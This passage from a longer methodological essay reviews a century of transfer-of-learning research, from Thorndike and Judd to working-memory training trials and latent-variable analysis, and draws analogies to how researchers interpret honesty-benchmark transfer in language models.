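Later experimenters used untrained groups more consistently. In 1911 Daniel Starch had eight people multiply three-digit numbers by one-digit numbers in their heads, 50 problems a day for 14 days, while seven others did not practice. The trained group gained more than twice as much as the untrained group on six other kinds of arithmetic (49 against 20 on Starch's scale), but the groups hardly differed on memory span for numbers. This is the kind of convergent and discriminant evidence that Campbell and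 Fiske asked for nearly fifty years later, although fifteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

In the same year W. G. Sleight reported on 84 schoolgirls, three-quarters of whom had spent six weeks memorising poetry, tables or the substance of prose passages. On average across ten memory tests, the trained groups beat the untrained group by only 5 to 10 points, whereas practice with the tests themselves raised scores by 52. Without the untrained group, Sleight could easily have attributed the large improvement in scores to the memorising.

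### Thorndike's study of school subjects

In 1924 Thorndike published a test of formal discipline on the scale that the doctrine required. About 8,500 high-school pupils took a test of reasoning at the beginning and end of a year, and Thorndike estimated how much each subject had contributed to their gains. A second study, in 1925–26, added 5,000 pupils. The estimates for some groups of subjects, in points on the test, were:

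| Subjects taken | 1922–23 | 1925–26 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, geometry, trigonometry | +2.33 | +3.64 | +2.99 |
| Civics, economics, psychology, sociology | +0.27 | +5.50 | +2.89 |
| Arithmetic and bookkeeping | +2.92 | +2.28 | +2.60 |
| Latin and French | +1.64 | −0.07 | +0.79 |
| Physical training | +0.66 | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| Cooking, sewing, stenography | −0.47 | +0.19 | −0.14 |
| Dramatic art | −0.29 | −0.67 | −0.48 |

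Mathematics did reasonably well, but Latin and French did no better than physical training. The traditional academic subjects (mathematics and languages) beat the average of physical training, cooking and drama by only 1.8 points. Pupils' ability at the start of the year mattered far more than their choice of subjects, because those who started with high scores gained the most whatever they studied.

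Thorndike used this to explain why formal discipline had seemed obviously true. Good thinkers had studied Latin and Greek, so these subjects appeared to produce good thinkers. Physical education and drama would appear to do the same if the ablest pupils all took them. Comparisons of finished language models can mislead in the same way. If developers tend to use a certain kind of training on their most capable models, that training will look beneficial in such a comparison.

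The pupils chose their own subjects, and adjusting for initial scores does not remove every difference between those who choose algebra and those who choose cooking. The estimates for the two years also correlate at only about 0.39 across all nine groups of subjects with available figures, and civics and economics moved from near the middle to the top. Even with thousands of pupils, Thorndike could show that the differences between subjects were small but could not rank the subjects reliably. Small differences in transfer need replication before anyone treats them as facts about the tasks.

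### Judd's underwater targets

Charles Judd, another American psychologist, believed that transfer depends on whether the learner has grasped a general principle. In 1908 he described an experiment, done with a colleague named Scholckow, in which boys of about eleven threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target was not where it appeared to be. One of the two groups had learned the theory of refraction beforehand. At first the groups did about equally well, because even the boys who knew the theory needed practice with the dart. When the experimenters reduced the depth to four inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

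For decades educators cited Judd's experiment as evidence that understanding produces transfer. Judd said teachers had judged the groups equally bright, but he did not report how many boys took part, what the experimenters told them, or any scores, so readers cannot tell whether the difference at four inches was large or could have arisen by chance.

Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried a similar experiment in 1941. They first found that darts bounced off the water, and that boys throwing at a seven-inch target in the open missed it 1,520 times in 3,400. They switched to an air gun, which removed most of the problem of aim. Ninety boys of about fourteen then shot at a target under six inches of water until they had hit it three times in a row, and afterwards did the same at two inches. Thirty boys got no explanation, thirty read a short account of refraction, and thirty read the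 same account with one more sentence, which pointed out that the displacement grows with depth. The average number of shots each group needed was:

| Group | At six inches | At two inches | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 | 3.07 |
| Explanation | 8.50 | 5.37 | 3.13 |
| Explanation with the sentence on depth | 7.73 | 4.63 | 3.10 |

Hendrickson and Schroeder concluded that theory helps transfer. The boys with the fullest explanation did need fewer shots at two inches than the boys with none, and this is the only one of the six comparisons in which the difference exceeds two standard errors. But every group improved by about three shots between the depths, as the last column shows. The fullest explanation saved 1.4 shots at each depth, so it seems to have helped the boys equally with both problems rather than helping them carry their experience from one to the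 other. In percentages, the improvement rises from 34% with no explanation to 40% with the fullest, so here too the conclusion depends on the choice of formula.

This differs slightly from the effect Judd described, in which theory made no difference until the depth changed. The boys in 1941 were older, the gun required less skill than the dart, and the explanation may have been better. Any of these could account for the discrepancy. To establish that an explanation improves transfer, an experimenter has to show that it helps more on the second task than on the first.

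### Circularity

Judd took the experiment as evidence against identical elements, since the boys had transferred a general idea. But the result fits Thorndike's theory equally well. In a 1903 textbook, Thorndike had listed ideas of method and general principles among the most important identical elements. A boy who understands refraction has the same knowledge at four inches as at twelve, so that knowledge is an element common to both tasks. It is hard to think of a result from the water tank that would have contradicted either theory.

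The theory of identical elements was loose from the start. Thorndike and Woodworth explained the one large improvement on other shapes by saying that this person had noticed a tendency to guess too low and formed a habit of correcting for it. Because the habit was useful for both rectangles and circles, they counted it as an identical element. They took other people's failure to improve as evidence that practice has no mysterious general effect. Their explanation of the success is plausible, but they gave it after seeing the result, and the theory could have explained a failure equally well.

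The main logical problem in the study of transfer is that the only evidence of a shared element is the transfer it is meant to explain. If people improve on B after training on A, the theorist infers that A and B share an element. If they do not improve, the theorist infers that the tasks share none, or that the training did not change the shared one. A theory that fits every outcome equally well always has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no result should raise anyone's confidence in it.

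Researchers can make the same mistake with constructs. Suppose a researcher trains a model on one honesty benchmark, sees its score rise on a second, and concludes that both measure honesty. If the researcher then explains the transfer by saying that both benchmarks measure honesty, the argument is circular. Replacing "honesty" with "cautiousness" in both the conclusion and the explanation would not contradict any of the data. Transfer can confirm that two tasks share an element only if the researcher has identified that element in some other way, preferably before seeing the result.

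### Counting shared rules

In an experiment published in 1985 and developed into a book on transfer in 1989, the psychologists Mark Singley and John Anderson had people learn one of three computer text editors and then switch to another. Two were line editors, in which the user types commands that refer to lines of text, and one was a screen editor, in which the user moves a cursor around a page. According to Taatgen, Singley and Anderson made the idea of an element precise by representing the skill of using each editor as a set of production rules. A production rule states a condition and an action, such as "if the goal is to delete a word and the cursor is on it, then press a certain key." They wrote out the rules for each editor from an analysis of the task and counted how many the editors had in common.

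The prediction gives more weight to rules that people use more often. Suppose a typical edit in the new editor involves applying rules 12 times, and 4 of those applications use rules the person already knows from the old editor. The predicted transfer is 4/12, or 33%. The rules that the actual editors shared were mostly for planning, such as deciding which change to make next, while the rules for particular keystrokes differed. The two line editors shared more rules with each other than either did with the screen editor.

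This accounted for much of the transfer between editors, but not all of it. The model predicted 33% transfer between the line editors and the screen editor, but Taatgen reports that people showed 62%. The error shows that the model's prediction could fail, whereas Thorndike's theory made no comparable numerical prediction. Other work with the same approach was more successful. *Transfer between text editors (1987)* describes a test of a production-rule model's predictions of training time. The test used two nearly identical screen editors, one that took the command before the object and one that took the object before the command, and the results supported the predictions.

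The number of shared rules cannot fully explain transfer, though. In another experiment with a text editor, people who learned the same four groups of commands in different orders formed different ideas of how the editor worked, chose different commands and made different errors. A model based only on the rules in each task would also have to account for the learner's history to explain this.

Taatgen attributes the missing transfer to the size of the elements. A production rule usually performs several operations at once and refers to details of one task. Taatgen breaks the rules into much smaller steps that move or compare single pieces of information, whatever the information is about. A learner combines these steps into larger routines and can reuse a routine on any task with the same structure. Simulations of this kind match the text-editor results better than the original model did.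 They can also explain some transfer between tasks that look entirely different, including cases from working-memory training.

Making the elements smaller can make the theory circular again, because almost any two tasks share some elementary comparison. To avoid this, the theory has to predict how much transfer will occur. Taatgen's simulations do produce estimates of how much transfer occurs, but the text-editor data were already decades old, and a good fit to known results is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

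Nobody has a comparable list of rules for honesty. Before training a model, a researcher can still list what two honesty benchmarks have in common, such as the kind of pressure in the prompts, the subject matter and the form of the answers. Independent readers could rate each pair of tasks on these features, and the researcher could then check whether the ratings predict which pairs show transfer.

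### Stories, hints and Detterman's objection

A learner may possess the shared element and fail to use it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak's work with stories and hints is the best-known demonstration of this, and its figures have been central to the argument over whether transfer is common. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) uses a problem in which a doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. The paper pairs this problem with a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it contain mines that a large force would set off. He divides his army into small groups, which converge on the fortress along different roads.

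The share of people who found the converging solution in different conditions was:

| Condition | Share who solved the problem |
|---|---|
| No relevant story | about 10% |
| Story memorised among two irrelevant ones, no hint | 20% (3 of 15) |
| Story memorised among two irrelevant ones, with a hint | 92% (11 of 12) |
| Story memorised alone, before a hint | 43% (16 of 37) |
| Story memorised alone, after a hint | 76% (28 of 37) |

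The hint said only that one of the earlier stories might help. People who did not get the hint remembered the story just as well, recalling an average of 34 of its 43 parts, compared with 32 for those who did. Gick and Holyoak thought that perhaps only one of the three people in the second row who succeeded without prompting had used the analogy. The 43% in the fourth row includes two people who solved the problem before seeing the story. Pedone (2001) gives similar typical rates for the 1980 and 1983 studies: about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, 30% with a story but no hint, and a further 50% after a hint.

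Gick and Holyoak (1983) looked for ways to produce transfer without a hint. Neither a diagram nor a statement of the general principle alongside a single story helped much. Reading two stories with the same solution worked better. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe this result and add that transfer rose with the quality of the general idea people extracted from the two stories. But Spencer and Weisberg (1986) found no spontaneous transfer from two stories when the problem came in a different setting from the stories.

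Douglas Detterman, an intelligence researcher, argued from results like these in 1993 that real transfer is rare, and that many studies claiming to find it had more or less told their subjects that the earlier material applied. A person who uses an earlier story after hearing that it may help has followed an instruction. Nobody gives that instruction in ordinary life, and noticing that old knowledge applies is a large part of what teachers hope their pupils will learn.

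Others contest this because the hint did not tell people how the story applied, so they still had to work out that soldiers correspond to rays and the fortress to the tumour. Hints also have a legitimate purpose. Researchers compare groups with and without a hint to study how people retrieve relevant knowledge, which is a separate step from applying it (Novick and Holyoak, 1991). And in the experiment where people memorised only this story, about 35% seem to have used its solution before any hint, against a base rate of about 10%. Detterman could answer that getting a strange problem just after memorising a strange story in a psychology laboratory is already a fairly broad hint.

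Detterman seems right that success after a hint is poor evidence of what people do unprompted, but it still shows what they can do with their training, so it can still be evidence about shared knowledge. An experimenter should decide whether a claim is about what learners can do or what they will do unprompted, and give the control group the same cues as the trained group. Cues are easy to introduce by accident. For example, a benchmark with the same layout as a model's training examples may prompt the model to behave as it did in training, much as the experimenter's hint prompted the students.

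Learners can also fail to notice unprompted transfer. Taatgen describes a 2011 study by Day and Goldstone in which people learned to control a ball that oscillated between two elastic bands. This later helped them stabilise the population of a simulated city, a task with the same underlying principle. Day and Goldstone thought people had reused parts of their mental model of the ball without drawing an explicit analogy. A learner's failure to report a connection is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

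### How far is far?

In 1993 Detterman wrote that reviewers almost all agreed that little transfer occurs, but some psychologists disagreed outright. In 1998 Diane Halpern wrote that numerous studies had shown that people can learn critical thinking in ways that carry over to new situations. In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued that such disagreements persisted partly because researchers had never defined far transfer. One researcher might count solving a new type of problem in the same classroom as far transfer, while another might count only solving a problem at work ten years later.

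Barnett and Ceci proposed describing each experiment along nine dimensions. Three concern the content of what people transfer:

- the skill, which may be a fixed procedure or a general principle
- the change in performance, which may be in speed, accuracy or approach
- the demands on memory, which are lower if someone tells the learner what to use

The other six describe how the context of the test differs from that of the training. They are the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose of the activity, whether people work alone or together, and the medium, such as writing or speech.

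On this scheme, Gick and Holyoak's experiment tests far transfer in one respect and near transfer in most others. The field of knowledge changed from war to medicine, but people read the story and solved the problem in the same session, in writing and as part of a university experiment. Success would therefore not show that people use the lesson at work a year later, while failure is more striking because so much else stayed the same.

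A critic could reply that the scheme describes the confusion without resolving it. It has no common scale, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether a change of subject is a greater distance than a month's delay. Even if each of the six context dimensions had only two levels, near and far, there would be 64 kinds of context to test, and a typical experiment covers one or two. Barnett and Ceci found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but wrote that the conditions critical to many key questions were untested.

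The scheme is still useful for checking conclusions, because evidence of transfer supports a general claim only along the dimensions that the experiment varied. If a model trained to be honest in short written conversations is also honest in such conversations on other topics, that is evidence that its honesty transfers across topics. The model may still behave differently on a long task with software tools.

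### Preparation for future learning

In 1999, John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz objected to the usual test of transfer. In most experiments, people must apply what they learned to a new problem on the first attempt, without books or help. Bransford and Schwartz called this sequestered problem solving. Outside laboratories, people can usually look things up, ask questions and try again. Previous education may matter mostly because it helps them learn the new task faster, an effect Bransford and Schwartz called preparation for future learning.

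Their own earlier work on teaching psychology illustrates the difference. Some students analysed contrasting sets of data from classic experiments and then heard a lecture that explained the findings. Others summarised a textbook chapter before the same lecture. The first group was better at predicting the results of a new experiment. Students who analysed the data but heard no lecture did poorly, so a test before the lecture would have suggested that the analysis was useless, even though it prepared students to understand the lecture.

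In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth warned that their experiments measured ability on a single test and not "the ability to improve". They allowed that training in one task might leave performance on another unchanged and yet help people learn it faster. For nearly a century afterwards, most tests of transfer were one-shot.

The proposal makes negative results harder to interpret. Some psychologists may worry that it can explain away any failure to find transfer, because a defender can always say that the benefit would have appeared after more learning. An experimenter can test that explanation by measuring savings, or how much faster the trained group learns the new task than a control group. If the trained group learns no faster, the explanation is wrong too.

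However, a faster learner may not have acquired the construct of interest. The students who analysed data may have become more curious about the lecture, or better at spotting what would be tested. If learners show no gain on their first attempt, this shows only that they cannot yet apply anything useful they may have learned. Only a test that includes some opportunity to learn can show that the training left them no better prepared.

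### Whose similarity?

In all these experiments, the researcher decides in advance which tasks are similar and what would count as using the earlier lesson. Joanne Lobato, who studies mathematics education, argues that learners may see quite different similarities. She taught pupils to find the slope of a staircase by dividing the height of a step by its depth. Most could do this, but fewer than half could find the slope of a playground slide. By the usual standard, they had failed to transfer the idea of slope.

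When Lobato examined the pupils' reasoning, she found that the earlier lessons had influenced it a good deal. Many pupils looked for something like a stair in the picture of the slide and measured whatever seemed to fit, such as the platform at the top. The experimenter saw both objects as examples of a ratio, while the pupils saw that only one had steps. They had carried over something from the lessons, though not what the experimenter had meant to teach. Lobato therefore recommends looking for any influence of earlier learning on how people approach a new task, whether or not it leads to the right answer.

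Dinsmore (2014) counts the anthropologist Jean Lave among those who doubt the value of transfer research as usually practised or want it to take more account of cultural context. On such a view, how people use arithmetic in a shop, for example, depends on what they are trying to do there, and a laboratory problem that a psychologist considers equivalent may be a different activity to them.

The obvious objection to Lobato's definition is that it makes transfer too easy to find. Earlier experience influences almost everything people do, so an investigator who can count any influence after the fact will usually find one. This is the same circularity problem that identical elements had, except that the similarity is now one the learner sees. The definition also doesn't resolve teachers' original concern, because a pupil who looks for stairs on a slide still cannot find its slope.

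Lobato's approach works better as a source of predictions. If pupils have learned to look for stairs, they should do well on a ramp with steps drawn on it, do badly on a smooth ramp, and make a particular error when a picture contains a misleading platform. If they have learned the ratio but calculate carelessly, their errors should be spread more evenly. Similarly, a researcher may train a model on honest answers about corporate press statements, intending to teach it honesty, while the model learns to distrust press offices. Testing it on a truthful press statement and on a lie told to a friend would distinguish the two, because a model that distrusts press offices should wrongly challenge the first and overlook the second. An experimenter should check which features of the task the learner is responding to before inferring a shared construct from a gain, or its absence from a failure.

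## Cognitive training trials: telling a better test score from a better ability

In the 2000s companies began selling computer exercises that they advertised as improving memory, attention and problem-solving. Many of the exercises trained working memory, the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind while using them. People with good working memory also tend to have high fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. Psychologists hoped that training working memory would improve fluid intelligence, and they ran well over a hundred comparisons to test this. They faced the same difficulty as someone who trains an AI model on one benchmark and tests it on another. A higher score on an intelligence test could mean that people had become more intelligent, or only that they had got better at that test.

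The hope that training working memory would improve reasoning rested on correlations between the two abilities. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews this evidence. An influential early paper found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 in four samples and concluded that reasoning is little more than working-memory capacity. Later analyses that pooled many studies found average correlations between 0.48 and 0.85. All of these correlations describe differences between people, so they don't show whether improving one person's working memory would improve that person's reasoning.

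### One test and an untrained control group

Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported that training working memory improved fluid intelligence. They trained people on a task called the dual n-back. Every few seconds, a square appears at one of several positions on a screen while a voice speaks a letter, and the person presses a key if the position or the letter matches the one from n steps earlier. The program raises n when the person does well and lowers it when the person does badly. People trained for about 25 minutes a day, for 8, 12, 17 or 19 sessions. Before and after training, they took a test of fluid intelligence in which they chose the missing shape that would complete the pattern in a grid.

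The trained groups gained more on this test than control groups that took it twice with no training in between. The advantage was about 0.68 standard deviations, equivalent to about ten points on an IQ scale, and it seemed to grow with the number of sessions. Jaeggi and colleagues concluded that people can improve their fluid intelligence without practising intelligence tests.

In *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (2013), Redick, Shipstead and colleagues examined the 2008 result, which combined four small studies, some with only seven or eight people in a group. People who trained for 8 sessions took one grid test, and everyone else took a longer one. Those with 12 or 17 sessions had ten minutes for the longer test, and those with 19 had twenty. Because the test and the time limit varied with the amount of training, the apparent effect of more training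 is hard to interpret. Taken separately, only two of the four studies found transfer.

Larger groups would not have fixed two other weaknesses. Both versions of the test used grids of shapes, so a gain could have come from a skill specific to such puzzles. The control groups also did nothing between the tests, and someone who has spent weeks on a demanding program and expects it to help may try harder the second time.

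### Active controls and many tests

The remedy for the second weakness is an active control group, which trains equally hard at something that should leave the ability in question unchanged. Matched control training serves the same purpose for a language model. Redick and colleagues used a visual search task, in which people found a letter F among similar shapes and reported which way it faced. Earlier studies of more than 500 people had found that performance on such tasks was unrelated to working-memory capacity. Like the n-back, the search task got harder as people improved.

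Twenty-four young adults trained on the dual n-back, 29 trained on visual search and 20 did not train. The trained groups completed 20 sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Everyone took 17 other tests before training, halfway through and afterwards. Eight measured fluid intelligence with shapes, words or numbers, and the rest measured multitasking, working memory, knowledge and perceptual speed. Both trained groups became much better at their own task, but neither gained significantly more than the other groups on any of the 17 tests.

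The n-back group nevertheless reported a benefit more often. Ten of its 23 members who answered the question said the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with five of the 49 other participants. They were also more likely to say their memory had improved. This difference in belief is a flaw in the control, but it should have favoured the n-back group, which still showed no advantage.

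The trial had limits. Scores on three of the intelligence tests were already close to the maximum, and the researchers did not assign everyone strictly at random. They calculated that they had a better than 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but they could have missed a small one.

Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013), in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, ran a similar trial with somewhat more training. Twenty people practised the dual n-back for 40 minutes a day over 20 sessions, 19 practised tracking several moving objects on a screen, and 19 did neither. Some of the average scores before and after were:

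| Test | N-back group | Object-tracking group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-back accuracy | 1.09 → 2.60 | 1.14 → 1.38 | 1.15 → 1.41 |
| Tracking speed | 6.3 → 7.2 | 6.8 → 14.3 | 6.1 → 6.4 |
| Operation span (working memory) | 47.4 → 58.5 | 47.0 → 51.7 | 51.6 → 60.1 |
| Raven's matrices (fluid intelligence) | 13.3 → 13.2 | 13.6 → 13.3 | 13.3 → 12.7 |
| Wechsler matrix reasoning (fluid intelligence) | 13.0 → 13.4 | 12.9 → 14.7 | 12.6 → 13.7 |
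| Vocabulary | 14.5 → 16.1 | 14.3 → 15.9 | 13.7 → 15.4 |

Each kind of training greatly improved the trained task and hardly affected the other. The n-back group gained 11 points on operation span, in which people remember items while checking sums. The object-tracking group gained about 5 and the untrained group gained 8.5, so the n-back group's gain is weaker evidence of transfer when compared with the untrained group's than with the object-tracking group's.

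The row for Wechsler matrix reasoning shows how a single test can mislead. The object-tracking group gained 1.8 points and the n-back group only 0.4, a statistically significant difference by the usual standard. But neither group improved on Raven's matrices, a similar test. A researcher who had used only the Wechsler test might have concluded that object tracking improves reasoning. With a dozen independent tests and no real effects, the chance that at least one would reach significance is about 46%.

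Before training, n-back accuracy correlated 0.50 with scores on Raven's matrices across all 58 participants. If n-back skill itself had produced this correlation, the n-back group's improvement should have brought roughly three more correct answers on Raven's, but the group's Raven's scores did not improve. For n-back practice, at least, the correlation across people poorly predicted what training would change.

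Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2017), in *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, compared 25 people who trained working memory at home for six weeks with 24 who trained processing speed and 27 who did not train. The groups began with similar motivation and expectations of improvement. On every test, the data favoured no effect over some effect, as measured by Bayes factors, which are ratios of how likely the data are under each hypothesis. A non-significant result alone could not have supported that conclusion, since a trial too small to detect an effect can also produce one. But the analysis included only 76 of the 187 people invited to take part, partly because the researchers removed anyone who trained too little. People who persist with a program may differ from those who don't.

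### Pooling the trials

Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, pooled 87 publications containing 145 comparisons between trained and control groups. Such reviews usually express effects as Hedges' g, the trained group's extra gain in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. Compared with active controls, the average effects were:

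| Tests taken after training | Approximate g |
|---|---|
| The trained tasks, or tasks almost identical to them | 0.8 |
| Other tests of working memory | 0.3 |
| Reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic | under 0.1 |

The effect shrinks as the test becomes less like the training, as Thorndike's theory of identical elements would predict. A general improvement in the mind should also have raised scores on the tests in the last row, since they depend on working memory too.

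The measured effects depended heavily on the quality of the trials. An earlier review by Melby-Lervåg and Hulme found an average effect on nonverbal ability of 0.38 in trials with untreated controls and 0.00 in trials with treated ones. Clark and colleagues report that in the 2016 analysis the average was 0.01 for trials with treated controls and at least 20 people per group. The five largest effects for adults all came from smaller groups and a single test. In four of those five, the control group's scores fell, for no obvious reason, by more than the trained group's rose. Subtracting the control group's change added this unexplained fall to the measured effect of training.

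Au and colleagues (2015) reached a more favourable conclusion in a meta-analysis of n-back training in healthy adults. Across 24 samples, they found an average effect on fluid intelligence of 0.24, or between three and four IQ points. *Reliable gains?* (Bogg and Lasecki, 2015) reanalysed these data. The groups averaged about 20 people, so a typical study had only an 11% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.24. Four of the 24 studies had found a clear effect, close to the two or three expected at that rate, and Bogg and Lasecki saw no sign that researchers had been hiding failures.

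Bogg and Lasecki then estimated the result of a perfectly precise study by extrapolating from the relation between each study's result and its margin of error. The estimate was 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to 0.78. They treated this as indistinguishable from zero, which is correct, but the interval also includes 0.24 and Jaeggi's original 0.68, so these two dozen small studies could not settle the question either way.

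Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined meta-analyses of working-memory training in children and adults, and of video-game, music and chess training. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, with an average effect size of about 0.3, or 0.19 after adjusting for placebo effects and unpublished failures. After the same adjustments, the average effect on reasoning, language and other distant abilities was zero, with no true variation between programs or populations.

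Where a statistical check gave no sign of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally used whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero. This rule favoured a finding of no effect, but their conclusion doesn't depend entirely on it. In ordinary schoolchildren, trials with active controls gave uncorrected average effects of 0.43 for memory tasks and 0.01 for everything else.

### Separating an ability from its tests

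These reviews mostly average the results of single tests, and a gain on a single test could always mean either that the ability improved or that only the test score did. Researchers use latent-variable analysis, with several tests of each ability, to try to distinguish these explanations. They apply the linear model of transfer described earlier to each person's scores, adding a starting point for each test and a part specific to that test. They estimate the loadings from how people's scores vary together.

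An invented example shows the idea. Three reasoning tests have loadings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and after training the trained group has gained four points more than the control group on Test 1. The gains on the other two tests show where those four points came from:

| Test | Loading | Reasoning rises by 4 units | A trick improves Test 1 only | Reasoning rises by 2 units, and the trick adds 2 points |
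|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Test 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Test 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Before the trial, the researchers decide which tests belong to which ability, preferably tests that use different materials, such as words, numbers and shapes. They then fit a model in which the loadings and starting points must be the same before and after training, and in the trained and control groups. This condition, called strong measurement invariance, means that a person with a given level of ability should get the same score on each test with or without the training. If the model fits much worse with this restriction than without it, the training has changed how at least one test relates to the ability. In the fourth column of the table, for instance, the starting point of Test 1 has risen by four points. If the restriction holds, and only then, the researchers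 estimate how much the ability itself has changed and compare the change in the two groups.

A trial can pass the check even if the intended ability did not change, because the analysis detects a change in whatever the tests have in common, which can include a nuisance factor. If all three reasoning tests are taken on a computer with a strict time limit, training that makes people quicker with a mouse could raise all three scores. If those gains are roughly in proportion to the loadings, they look the same in the model as gains from better reasoning. A small trial may also pass the check because it has too few people to reveal a violation.

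### The COGITO study

Researchers in Berlin applied this method in the COGITO study, published in 2010. They had 101 adults in their twenties or early thirties and 103 adults aged 65 to 80 practise for about a hundred daily sessions of an hour each. Jaeggi's longest program had taken about eight hours. The participants practised six tasks of perceptual speed, three of working memory and three of episodic memory, such as remembering lists of words. Another 83 people took the tests before and after but did not practise. The tests took ten sessions each time.

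The extra gains of the trained groups at the level of abilities, in standard deviations, were:

| Ability | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, on tasks similar to those practised | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Episodic memory | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Reasoning | 0.19 | −0.02 |

The two gains in working memory and the younger adults' gains in episodic memory and reasoning were statistically significant. The younger adults' gain in reasoning would be about three IQ points. It is the best evidence in this literature that training can improve an ability, because it appeared in what a varied set of reasoning tests had in common rather than in a single test.

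On Raven's matrices, the most popular test in this field, the older adults gained 0.54 standard deviations more than their control group. On the verbal, numerical and spatial reasoning tests in a separate battery, their extra gains were −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01. A trial that used only Raven's would have reported a substantial rise in older adults' intelligence. The researchers suggested that the battery's stricter time limits may have prevented older people from showing an improvement. That is possible, but the gain would still depend on the test conditions.

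The researchers had also included three other working-memory tests that were less like the practised tasks. These did not meet the conditions for invariance, so the researchers did not estimate a change in ability from them. Many people had scored close to the maximum on two of the three before training began.

COGITO had no active control group, so greater effort or confidence could account for some of the gains. The researchers tried to rule this out by checking which gains went together, since general enthusiasm should have raised them all. Gains on the unpractised episodic-memory tasks correlated with gains on the practised ones (0.58), but not significantly with gains in working memory (0.25). However, people who improved more on the practised episodic-memory tasks also tended to improve more in working memory (0.52), so the separation was incomplete. The researchers could not make this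 check for reasoning, the most interesting result, because the gains differed too little from person to person. The reasoning gain of 0.19 is also smaller than the average of 0.38 that Melby-Lervåg and Hulme found in trials with untreated controls, and that average effect disappeared in trials with treated controls.

In a 2014 critique of cognitive training research, Noack and colleagues called for convergent and discriminant evidence in the gains themselves. They found that most studies neither analysed gains at the level of abilities nor tested for both kinds of evidence.

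### Gains from taking a test twice

People usually do better on an intelligence test the second time they take it, even with no training. All three of Thompson's groups gained about 1.6 points on vocabulary, although no one would expect tracking objects or doing nothing to teach people words. These retest gains show what the pattern of gains looks like when scores rise but the ability presumably stays the same.

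General intelligence, or g, is the factor that all the tests in an intelligence battery share, though some tests load on it more strongly than others. In Redick's trial, the two versions of Raven's had loadings of 0.71 and 0.67, while two tests of comparing strings of letters or numbers had loadings of 0.21 and 0.16. Redick and colleagues argued that if training improved fluid intelligence, scores should rise most on the tests with the highest loadings.

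In 2007, te Nijenhuis and colleagues analyzed score gains from retesting in 64 studies with almost 27,000 participants. After statistical corrections, the correlation between a test's loading on general intelligence (g) and its score gain was −1.00. Scores rose least on the tests that depended most on general intelligence, as one would expect if people had learned only how to take particular tests.

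This method is weaker than a latent-variable analysis. An intelligence battery contains perhaps a dozen tests, so each study's correlation is based on only a dozen points. The tests with low loadings may also differ from the others in some relevant way. Copying symbols quickly, for example, is easier to improve by repetition than solving unfamiliar puzzles. A negative correlation is therefore good evidence against a broad rise in g, but it can't rule out a small rise hidden by larger gains from practice. The method is also of little use for a trial such as Redick's, where training produced no extra gains to compare.

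### What the failures say about the two abilities

Redick's n-back group did not improve on the two other tests of working memory either, so the training may not have improved working memory. In that case, the trial provides little evidence about what a better working memory would do, and only weak evidence that working memory and fluid intelligence are less closely related than the correlations implied. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* finds the same ambiguity throughout the field, and adds that transfer can also fail to appear because the tests don't match the theory well.

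Trials in which other working-memory scores did improve are more informative. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues trained people on tasks that combine remembering with a second activity. Participants' scores rose on similar tasks with different materials, but not on tests of fluid intelligence.

Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka (2017), in *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory, with No Transfer Effects*, found something similar in 69 children aged eight to ten. After ten sessions of working-memory games, 42 children did much better on an operation-span test, while 27 who played other games did slightly worse. On Raven's matrices, the working-memory group gained 1.7 points and the other group 0.5. Evidence of transfer would require a significant difference between these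 gains, and there was none, although only the first gain was statistically significant by itself. A more serious problem with the trial was that parents chose the group, and the children who trained working memory started almost eight points ahead on Raven's.

Training may raise people's scores on several memory tests without improving their memory. Sala and colleagues mention that people may learn strategies that work on a whole class of similar tasks, such as grouping items into threes. So a team that uses training to test the link between two abilities first has to show that the training changed the first ability, which is the same problem as showing that it changed the second.

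Hagemann and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by disrupting working memory instead of training it. They had 60 people solve Raven's problems while doing one of four secondary tasks that each occupied a particular part of working memory. The task that occupied the part responsible for controlling attention lowered scores, and the manipulation explained 15% of the variation between people. In a second experiment, the same interference explained 40% of the variation on tests of working memory itself. This suggests that working memory contributes to reasoning, which the training trials had failed to demonstrate. The evidence isn't conclusive, because doing two things at once could also lower scores by making people hurried or frustrated. But an ability that is hard to strengthen may be easy to disrupt, and researchers can use either kind of change to test whether two scores depend on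 it.

### The best case for training

Defenders of training can argue that an average over many programs hides the ones that work. N-back training has the most favourable record. Even in the 2016 meta-analysis, it had a small but significant effect of 0.15 on nonverbal ability in adults against treated controls, although Clark and colleagues note that removing one problematic study made the effect non-significant. Defenders can add that people respond differently to training. In a 2011 trial with children, Jaeggi and colleagues found transfer only among those who improved a good deal at the n-back.

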